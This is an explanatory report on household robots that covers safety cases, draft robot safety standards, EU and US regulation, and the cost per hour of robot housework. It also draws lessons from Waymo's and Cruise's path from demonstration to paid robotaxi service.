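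Since each measure leaves gaps, developers can combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One part of the argument might estimate injuries from collisions:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × share of people missed × share of misses that lead to contact × share of contacts that injure

If a robot encounters people ten times an hour, its detector misses one person in 10,000, a tenth of those misses lead to contact, and one contact in 1,000 causes an injury, the robot will injure someone about once in 10 million hours. The detector would have to be a thousand times better if it were the only safeguard, but the robot's soft, slow body makes injury from contact rare. A safety case can therefore support a robot whose software nobody could rate at level d.

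The numbers are illustrative, and they all have to describe the same situations. For example, if the detector mostly misses crawling babies, the last factor should be the chance of injuring a baby, not an average adult. The pan handle needs its own branch of the argument. The evidence for that branch would have to come mostly from tests of the robot's judgment in many kitchens, and there is no agreed way to run those tests.

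### Unfinished standards

Three international standards matter most for these robots, and all three were still drafts at their latest known status.

| Standard | Covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft awaiting formal approval, June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing mobile robots in industry | Committee draft under review, June 2026 |
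| IEC 63682 | Robots for household and similar use | Draft released for comment in the UK, January 2026 |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) registered the final draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* on July 24, 2025. The draft was still awaiting approval 11 months later, though it may have passed its final vote since. Manufacturers can use the first edition, from 2014, until the new one replaces it. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on September 21 that a guide for the trade publication Robot Magazine had examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published.

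ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is further from completion. It addresses the power-off problem by covering robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The British standards body BSI says the project is needed because existing industrial standards leave out the hazards of active balancing. But the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers makers of household robots to other standards such as ISO 13482. Prather and Keller write that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stand up without active control. Current standards therefore cover balancing robots for the home poorly.

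BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the British version of a draft by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the closest match to household robots by title. The IEC writes many of the safety standards for domestic appliances, so its draft may suit a robot sold in shops better than a factory standard would.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the revised ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards such as incorrect autonomous decisions but has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots interact. People and robots react to each other, so a robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone. For example, an elderly man might step aside for the robot and trip on a rug. Lee adds that the groups that write the standard do not systematically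 include older adults, who are often the intended users.

Lee also objects to the lack of enforcement, but enforcement is a job for governments, since ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The objection about test methods is stronger, because without an agreed test, two assessors could disagree about whether the same robot is safe.

Some existing standards measure performance rather than safety. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes the first international standard for walking robots, which tests them on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The Chinese standards call for a robot to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time with one arm, and fragile or soft ones at least 85% of the time. A robot could meet that target and still drop one glass in seven. These tests make products easier to compare, but a good score does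 not certify that a robot is safe.

### European and American law

In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, manufacturers can assess most machines themselves but must involve an outside assessment body for six high-risk categories. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines that contain such systems.

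Under this rule, whether a robot needs an outside assessor depends on what its learned software does. A robot that folds towels with a neural network but relies on a conventional controller to limit its force might not need one, while a robot that relies on a self-evolving network to detect people would. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that its maker trains and freezes before sale. The regulation also exempts household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, so some home robots may have to meet those rules instead.

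Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Previously, a machine with an AI safety component could have had to meet the technical requirements of both laws. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains the new arrangement in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation through further legislation that must apply by August 2, 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use suitable standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The Machinery Regulation's own health and safety requirements still apply from January 2027.

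The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A network that moves a 66-kilogram machine around a kitchen would probably not qualify for this exemption. But the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, so a company that keeps self-evolving software out of its safety functions may avoid both the assessment and the high-risk classification. That gives companies a legal reason to prefer the simple safety layer.

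The United States relies more on recalls and lawsuits after a sale. Most consumer products don't need federal approval before they are sold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets mandatory rules for some products and can seek recalls, and companies must report serious hazards to it. Injured people can sue under state law over a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. In many states, a design claim depends on whether a safer, practical alternative existed, so a soft robot on wheels could become evidence against the maker of a hard one on legs. EU countries have strict product liability too, in addition to their rules on what companies may sell.

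The United States does restrict some robots before sale, but for reasons of national security. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of unacceptable risks, as Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) reports. New models cannot get the authorization they generally need for import or sale. This could block a foreign humanoid even if it were perfectly safe around children, while domestic humanoids face no comparable test for the risk of falling on a child.

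A robot without a safety certificate may still be legal to sell, as 1X's sales of its home humanoid suggest. But because standards are missing, the robot's maker cannot be sure what a court, an insurer or a European regulator will later accept. Compliance and insurance also add to the robot's price.

### Whether people will accept the risk

Some people expect society to accept household robots despite injuries, as it accepted cars. Companies are not waiting for every standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and notes that makers already have large pre-orders, although the standards are not ready.

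About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one death per 2.8 million hours of driving. If a million household robots ran four hours a day with the same death rate per hour, they would kill more than 500 people a year. Governments would probably not accept that many deaths in exchange for help with housework.

People also get more from a car than most would get from a robot, and the driver usually takes the blame for a crash. A child visiting the home has not agreed to the robot's risks. Societies introduced driving licenses, crash tests and compulsory insurance to manage the risks of cars, and those measures require some estimate of the danger.

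A disabled person who could live alone with a robot's help might reasonably accept a risk that a family with a toddler would refuse, just as patients accept side effects from medicines that healthy people would not take. Regulators could allow for this by approving a robot for particular users and homes, but they have little experience to guide them. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional work, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics. The federation lists safety standards, high costs and a weak business case among the reasons adoption remains limited.

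### Whether greater intelligence would help

More intelligent software would probably make robots safer around hazards such as pans on a stove. Turning a pan's handle toward the wall takes some knowledge of what toddlers can reach and like to grab, which language models already have. Better AI could also help with certification by suggesting hazards that the engineers missed or searching simulations for dangerous situations. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs could show that a simple safety controller always slows the arm when its sensor reports a person. They could not prove that the sensor will detect every person, because nobody can mathematically specify every way a child might look to a camera.

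Greater intelligence also makes the hazard analysis longer. Engineers can list most of what might go wrong when a fixed arm folds napkins. If a robot will attempt any chore its owner can describe, they also have to consider ladders, bleach, medicines and visiting pets. Lee points out that industrial engineers can usually limit the task, the workspace and the people nearby, whereas a home robot limited that strictly would lose much of its value. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen may also stop behaving as it did when the assessor tested it.

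A smarter robot could therefore injure fewer people and still be harder to certify. For now, the easiest household robot to certify would probably be a light, slow machine on wheels that does two or three chores. It would need much less general intelligence than a humanoid that attempts every household chore.

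## What a household robot costs per hour of useful work

A household robot that is safe enough to sell may still not be worth buying. That depends on how much useful work it does as well as its price. A $20,000 robot that works most of the day can be a better purchase than a $5,000 one that runs out of things to do after ten minutes. The right comparison with a cleaner's hourly wage is the robot's cost per hour of human work it replaces.

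### The formula and an example

That cost, C, is roughly

C = k × [P / (L × h) + M / h + s × w + e + d]

A robot has a purchase price of P, lasts L years, and works h hours a year. Maintenance costs M a year. A remote helper who earns w an hour assists for a share s of the working time. Energy costs e an hour, and insurance and damage together cost d. The robot takes k times as long as a person to do the same work.

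The numbers in this example are illustrative. A $20,000 robot works two hours a day for three years, or 2,190 hours in all.

| Item | Cost per robot hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $9.13 | $9.13 |
| Maintenance at $2,000 a year | $2.74 | $11.87 |
| Remote helper at $20 an hour, a tenth of the time | $2.00 | $13.87 |

If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, replacing one hour of human work costs about $55. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so assuming four times is fairly generous to the robot. If it took ten times as long, the cost would be $139.

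Electricity adds little to the cost. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, so an hour of work uses about 4 cents' worth of electricity at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Insurance and damage are harder to estimate because insurers have so little experience with these robots. If they came to $500 a year, they and the electricity would raise the $55 to about $58. Failures also raise the cost. If a tenth of the robot's work is useless, every figure has to be divided by 0.9, and $55 becomes $62.

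American housekeeping cleaners earn around $17 an hour, and agencies often charge households $30 to $50. The example robot therefore costs more than a cleaner, but not vastly more. The comparison depends heavily on where the customer lives, because robot hardware costs about the same everywhere, while wages vary. In Geneva, where the minimum wage is roughly $30 an hour, a modest improvement in the robot could make it competitive. In an Indian city, where a part-time domestic worker may earn less than $2 an hour, the robot would have to become many times cheaper.

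Some customers would pay more than a cleaner's wage. A robot can tidy up at 10 p.m., and a disabled person may find help at any hour worth far more than the market price of cleaning. Rivière and Denain expect a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90% reliability to find a large market even at about $20,000. By the formula, that robot would be worth its price only if it worked long hours or its owners valued convenience highly.

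### Speed and working hours

The next table halves or doubles one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the $55 example.

| Input | Better case | Cost | Worse case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, compared with a person (4 times) | 2 times | $28 | 8 times | $111 |
| Work per day (2 hours) | 4 hours | $32 | 1 hour | $103 |
| Purchase price ($20,000) | $10,000 | $37 | $40,000 | $92 |
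| Working life (3 years) | 6 years | $37 | 1.5 years | $92 |
| Yearly maintenance ($2,000) | $1,000 | $50 | $4,000 | $66 |
| Time with a remote helper (10%) | 5% | $51 | 20% | $63 |

Speed has the largest effect on cost, but only if the robot has enough to do. At a quarter of human speed, two hours of robot work a day replaces half an hour of human work. If that half hour covers every chore the robot can do, a robot twice as fast would finish in one hour and then stand idle. The cost would fall only from $55 to $51, because the robot would need less of the helper's time.

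A slow robot can also make up for its speed by working longer, since its owner doesn't have to wait for it. At eight hours a day, the example robot would replace two hours of human work a day at a cost of only $20 per hour replaced, assuming it still lasts three years. If its joints wear out after 2,190 hours of use, it will last only nine months, and the cost will rise to about $47 per hour replaced. Running eight hours a day for three years would also take about 2,190 full battery charges, enough to wear out many lithium-ion batteries.

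Only a robot with a wide range of skills would have that much work to do in one home, so generality lowers the hourly cost by raising h, and it matters about as much as speed.

Very low estimates of robot labor costs usually assume nearly constant work, but no ordinary family has 24 hours of chores a day. The headline of ntv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026), a German picture series, raises the prospect of humanoids working around the clock for two dollars an hour. Buying and maintaining a $20,000 robot would cost only about $1 an hour if it worked 24 hours a day for three years. But paying a remote helper for a tenth of that time would add $2 an hour, and the robot would still have to work as fast as a person.

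### NEO's price and deliveries

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced 1X's terms for its home humanoid. Early buyers would pay $20,000 and get priority delivery in 2026. Others could subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot later. A refundable $200 deposit secured a place in the queue, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*.

NEO's subscription price of about $500 a month would buy 25 hours from a cleaner at $20 an hour. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would need 100 hours a month, or about 3.3 hours a day, to do as much. One battery charge covers that, so the price is not absurd if NEO can fill the time with useful work. However, *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* points out that people who can spend that much on a robot could already afford to have a stranger clean their home regularly.

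Customers reserved 10,000 NEOs in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). That shows strong interest, but if everyone paid only the deposit, 1X had collected $2 million, which it might have to return. Selling all 10,000 at full price would bring in $200 million.

Deliveries have lagged behind reservations. At the end of April 2026, 1X wrote that some customers would get their robots that year and others later, and that it was prioritizing its own staff, who would test NEOs at home. Its factory in Hayward, California, had made 17,000 motors by then. NEO has 75 powered joints, according to the manufacturer's specifications listed in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). If each joint has its own motor, 17,000 motors are enough for fewer than 230 robots.

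In May, heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. On October 9, Mchunu still described NEO as available for pre-order. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), updated on November 30, lists 1X among the American companies "still ramping up". It is unclear how many NEOs, if any, had reached paying customers by early December 2026.

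The main rivals are no further along in the home market. Tesla has delayed deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, attributes to problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026). Voxel, a two-legged home robot from the New York startup Tuesday Labs, still needs a major hardware redesign (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

| Robot | Price | Availability |
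|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Pre-order, with first deliveries due in 2026 |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | $20,000 (projected) | $200 deposit, with delivery in 2028 or later |
| Tesla Optimus | No consumer price yet | Customer deliveries planned for late 2027 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | On sale |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | Listed for sale |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | Company trials |

The prices for the G1 and Figure 03 come from Rivière and Denain. The G1 is cheaper than NEO, but a low purchase price is not much use if the robot cannot do the work. The best household demonstration Rivière and Denain found for the G1 was watering plants, and it spilled water on the floor and poured some onto the leaves.

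### Paying the remote helpers

The example assumes that a person helps for a tenth of the robot's working time. NEO was expected to need much more help than that at launch. Particle.news reported that 1X's staff in the United States would do most chores by teleoperation, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw no autonomous actions.

If a person controlled the robot the whole time, the helper's wages in the example would rise from $2 to $20 an hour. Over three years they would come to $43,800, more than twice the price of the robot, and replacing one hour of human work would cost $127. The cost could be even higher if the robot works slowly. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* describes a video in which NEO takes five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. If a person needs 15 seconds for that, an operator on $20 an hour would cost $400 for each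 hour of human work replaced, not counting the price of the robot.

1X may accept such losses for a while because the sessions also produce training data. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, describes NEO as part of a strategy to collect varied data from real homes, on the theory that such data is the best way to train general-purpose robots. Subscribers cover part of the cost of teleoperation, which 1X would have to bear in full if it collected the data in a laboratory. The strategy works only if the robots then need less and less help, since otherwise 1X would still be paying people to do chores remotely, at high cost.

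Staffing also has to allow for several robots needing help at once. Suppose ten robots each need help a tenth of the time, at random moments. One helper would be enough on average, but about 26% of the time two or more robots would need help at once, and some would have to wait. Large fleets are easier to staff. A thousand such robots would need 100 helpers on average, and 120 would be enough about 98% of the time, so the spare staff would add only a fifth to the wage bill. Real demand would be less even, since many families want the dishes done right after dinner.

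Hiring remote operators in a country with lower wages would reduce the cost, but the longer connection would make it harder to control the robot quickly, and some customers would object to people abroad seeing inside their homes.

### Motors, batteries and production volume

*The industrial keynotes were the substance* (Forberg, 2026) reports a breakdown of humanoid costs that André Scholz of Siemens presented at a September conference. Siemens is testing robots in its own factories, so it has less reason than a robot maker to understate their cost. Forberg's company sells robot training data, but that gives it no obvious reason to distort these figures.

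| Part | Share of cost | Share of a €30,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) | 62% | €18,600 |
| Mechanical structure | 13% | €3,900 |
| Power and wiring | 13% | €3,900 |
| Cameras, sensors and computers | 12% | €3,600 |

Cameras, sensors and computers account for only 12% of the robot's cost, so the joints are the obvious place to save money. NEO has 75 joints, with 44 in its two hands and 12 in its legs. Replacing the hands with simple grippers would therefore save more motors than replacing the legs with a wheeled base, although leg motors are bigger and probably cost more than finger motors. Simple grippers would also limit what the robot could do. Scholz recommends wheels unless a job requires legs, and two other speakers at the conference also favored wheels for most current uses.

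Siemens hopes that the cost of a robot will fall from about €250,000 for a prototype to €30,000. In many industries, the unit cost falls by very roughly 20% each time total production doubles. At that rate, this would take about nine and a half doublings, or a roughly 700-fold increase in total production. The first part of the fall may come sooner, because engineers build prototypes by hand, which makes them unusually expensive. Unitree already lists humanoids below the target price. 1X plans to increase its capacity tenfold, from 10,000 robots a year to 100,000 by the end of 2027. By the same rule, a tenfold rise in total production would roughly halve the cost.

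The production volume may come from robots that do no housework. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes Alex Zhou, founder of the robot company LinkerBot, who thinks only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Factories that make motors for entertainment robots can still learn to make motors more cheaply, which could lower the cost of household robots.

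Agility Robotics expects industrial sales to bring prices down and thinks a home humanoid must cost no more than a family car. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a related company. That is $300,000 each, far more than a family car, though the price may include services. If a home robot cost that much, the purchase alone would come to $137 an hour over the 2,190 hours in the example. Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from robot sales.

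Durability matters as much as price, because doubling a robot's life halves its purchase cost per hour. At the September conference, Forberg reports, Renault and its partner Wandercraft said that dexterous hands broke within days in trials with metal parts and that motors overheated after two to three hours of heavy lifting. Handling towels strains a robot much less than handling car parts, but no household humanoid has been in use long enough to confirm the three-year life assumed in the example.

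Repairs are another problem in the home. The example's $2,000 maintenance budget would cover ten technician visits a year at $200 each, with nothing left for parts. A factory can keep its own technicians and spare robots, and Boston Dynamics designed its latest Atlas humanoid so that staff can replace any limb in less than five minutes. Companies could design household robots the same way and send a new arm by courier. But they would need depots near their customers, and a depot is cheap per robot only when many people in the same city own robots.

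### Businesses that work and businesses that failed

A simple household robot can cost much less than human labor. A $500 robot vacuum that runs for an hour a day, lasts four years and needs $50 of brushes and filters a year would cost about 48 cents an hour. Even if it takes four times as long as a person, it replaces an hour of a person's vacuuming for about $2. It has only a few motors, never needs a remote operator, and can bump into a table leg without doing much harm. Rivière and Denain expect the $10 billion market for cleaning and mowing robots to double in the next five years.

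An expensive robot can also make economic sense if it works enough hours. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, according to Rivière and Denain. If it costs $400,000 and works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for five years, the purchase price comes to about $17 per hour of work. Yearly maintenance at 10% of the price, the same share as in the household example, raises that to $25. Stretch appears to be faster than a person, so this figure doesn't need to be raised to account for slower work. Stretch could therefore replace an hour of human work for less than half the cost in the household example, even though its price is 20 times that of NEO.

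Figure's pilot at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, gives some idea of how far humanoids are from such numbers. Figure 02 robots ran for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 72 an hour. If a single $130,000 robot had done all the work and then been scrapped, its purchase price would have come to $104 an hour, or $1.44 per part. A worker paid $30 an hour who loaded parts at the same rate would have cost 42 cents per part. To match that on purchase price alone, the robot would need to work for about 4,300 hours.

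The $130,000 is the price of a newer model. The pilot's cost per hour would be lower if the robots had years of useful life left, and higher if it included the wages of the engineers who set it up or if several robots shared the work. BMW's decision to pay for a pilot is therefore not evidence that the robots were cheaper than its workers. The pilot does show that a humanoid can do a repetitive factory job for over a thousand hours, though that is only 57% of the working time the household example assumes.

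The Japanese company Seven Dreamers Laboratories went bankrupt in 2019, before its laundry-folding machine, Laundroid, reached a mass market. The company planned to charge about $16,000 for the machine, which took roughly five to ten minutes per garment. If a family had folded 30 garments a day with it for five years, the purchase price would have come to 29 cents per garment. A person who folds a shirt in 15 seconds and values an hour at $20 does the same work for about 8 cents. Laundroid would have been a poor buy even if it never made a mistake, and it could do no other work when it wasn't folding laundry.

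A product can also succeed while its maker fails. iRobot, which introduced the Roomba vacuum in 2002 and sold tens of millions of robots, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 after years of competition from cheaper Chinese models. Robot vacuums continued to sell well. The same could happen to a company that develops a good household humanoid, so its bankruptcy would not prove that the technology was uneconomical.

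### How much better AI would save

Better AI and better hardware could each cut the $55 cost by more than half. In the next table, better AI doubles the robot's speed and removes the remote helper, while better hardware halves the price and maintenance bill and doubles the robot's life.

| Change to the example | Cost of replacing one hour of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $55 |
| Better AI | $24 |
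| Better hardware | $23 |
| Both | $7 |

Neither improvement alone would make the robot cheaper than a typical American housekeeper's wage, but both together would make it much cheaper. The exact results depend on the illustrative inputs, but the effects of the two improvements multiply because the speed factor applies to every dollar of hardware cost.

The remote helper is probably the easiest cost for better AI to reduce. In experiments at the AI company Anthropic, general-purpose AI models supervised a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm. Newer supervisors were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. Overall, the arm did slightly worse with a supervisor than without one. But the strongest supervisors helped with tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do alone, which are the tasks for which a household robot would call a person.

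Better AI should also lower the cost of teaching. According to Forberg, Renault and Wandercraft said that teaching a robot one new factory skill takes them six months. If that costs $200,000, spreading it over the 350 robots they plan to install by the end of 2027 adds $571 to the cost of each. A household cannot share the cost of a skill that only its own kitchen requires. But researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IPA needed only about four hours of teleoperation to teach a robot one cable-handling task. At $20 an hour for the operator, that would cost $80, which a family might pay to have a robot learn to use its awkward dishwasher. If an AI could learn from a single demonstration, the cost would be trivial.

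Speed depends on both software and hardware. AGIBOT thinks robots are slow mainly because they lack training data, and Physical Intelligence's robots did more work per hour after practice, using the same hardware. But better software cannot stop a motor from overheating, and even a very intelligent robot will be slow to carry laundry across a house if it keeps to 0.5 meters per second near people.

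The $24 for better AI also depends on the robot still having two hours of work a day at its new speed, equivalent to an hour of chores for a person. Folding laundry alone would rarely fill that hour. A robot that could also clear the table, clean the bathroom and put the shopping away might fill it, and most of what it would need for those extra chores is software.

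## What self-driving cars show about the time from demonstration to service

Self-driving taxis are the closest parallel to household robots among physical AI systems that have gone from demonstrations to a paid service. Both have to cope with unfamiliar situations, work close to people they could injure, and earn back the price of expensive hardware. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, took about 11 years to go from its first road tests to a driverless service open to the public.

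### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and by late 2010 its cars had completed ten 100-mile routes in California without the person behind the wheel taking over. The team could retry a route until it went well, so the completed routes were a demonstration and did not measure reliability.

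| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google begins road tests with a person behind the wheel |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car in Austin |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022–2024 | Service spreads to San Francisco, Los Angeles and, on a small scale, Austin |
| Early 2023 | Total driverless distance passes 1 million miles |
| June 2026 | Total driverless distance reaches 271 million miles |
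| October 2026 | Service covers 15 American metropolitan areas |

Waymo's service grew slowly at first and then very fast. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles more than two years after the Phoenix opening. Since then, the total has doubled about every five months on average. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. The company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

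Profit has taken even longer than service. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division has other businesses, so the loss is not Waymo's alone. Still, few makers of household robots have a parent company that could pay for so many years of development.

### What filled the years

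Developers spent much of the time between demonstration and service on rare situations. Corso recalls that self-driving cars "were supposed to be available in 2020" and blames unexpected events for much of the delay. As late as December 2025, one such event, a power cut in San Francisco, turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software already treated a dead light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and stopped cars blocked streets.

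Engineers also had to develop affordable sensors. Waymo's cars combine cameras and radar with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. One high-end lidar unit used to cost about $75,000. Waymo designed its own and said in 2017 that it had cut the cost by 90%. Its newest vehicle, the Ojai van, has 13 cameras, down from 29 on the previous generation. All riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use the van by August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Before Waymo opens a new area, its staff also drive around it to map the lanes, curbs and signs in detail.

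The cars still need human help. When a car is unsure what to do, it can contact a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route while the software keeps control of the car. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from an analysis of data from California's regulator, 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles.

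This help probably costs little. The stops averaged 73 an hour across California, so if each took two minutes, two or three people would have been busy at a typical moment. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, a car would need help for about 0.4% of its driving time, compared with 10% for the household robot in the earlier cost example.

Regulation had gaps that took years to fill. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explained that federal vehicle standards did not address automated driving, so a car could meet all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". California required its own permits, which let the state stop a company it no longer trusted.

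### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Developers could not determine by test driving alone whether their cars were as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to safety*, a study from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to calculate the distance required. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to go that far.

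A more realistic test, in which some crashes are fatal, takes much longer. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles, over 225 years, for only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are easier to study because they are far more common. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough if the cars performed perfectly.

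Kalra pointed out in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks. But as with household robots, the cars would have to be in use before the evidence of their safety existed.

Waymo avoided this problem by starting on a small scale and combining several kinds of evidence. It tested its cars with people behind the wheel, reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation to see what its software would have done, and tested how well the cars avoided collisions. It presents such evidence in a safety case before it releases a new version, then checks the conclusion against crash data.

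Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one of these crashes, in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the 2024 national rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

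Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, reaching 5 billion miles would take 24 years, but a fleet five times as large could do it in about five. Software updates would complicate the result, as they do for household robots.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

For injuries, the evidence is already strong. Waymo compares its driverless record through June 2026 with human driving in the same areas:

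| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row represents about 3 crashes by Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 expected for average drivers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal road-safety agency, and the human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human crash rates toward the areas where its cars drive most.

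Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Other differences are harder to correct for. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars with fewer safety features. The data also include little driving in snow. Waymo opened its Denver service to the public only in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

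An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large benefit over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had a 4% increase based on a small sample.

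This evidence applies only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Cruise's collapse

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was once Waymo's closest American rival. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

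Pulling over, usually a sensible response to a minor collision, was dangerous here because the software had not detected the person under the car. A household robot that retreats to its charging dock after a fault could make a similar mistake if a child's sleeve were caught in its arm.

Cruise's handling of the crash made matters worse. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff had tried to show officials the full video but did not point out that the car had moved again. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing cost and competition.

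IIHS attributed 50 likely police-reportable crashes to Cruise from 2021 to 2024, but without mileage figures, that count cannot be used to judge whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Officials had to rely partly on what the company told them, so losing their trust was enough to stop the service. Makers of household robots will depend on trust even more, because most of the robots' accidents will happen where there are no witnesses or police reports.

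### Whether robotaxis needed general intelligence

On one view, robotaxis show that deployment is a separate problem from general intelligence. Waymo opened its public service two years before ChatGPT was released, and nobody thought its software could do a lawyer's job or plan a holiday. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan uses Waymo as an example of how long even a breakthrough technology takes to reach the market. Lowering sensor prices, obtaining permits and collecting crash statistics would have taken years even if the driving software had been excellent from the start.

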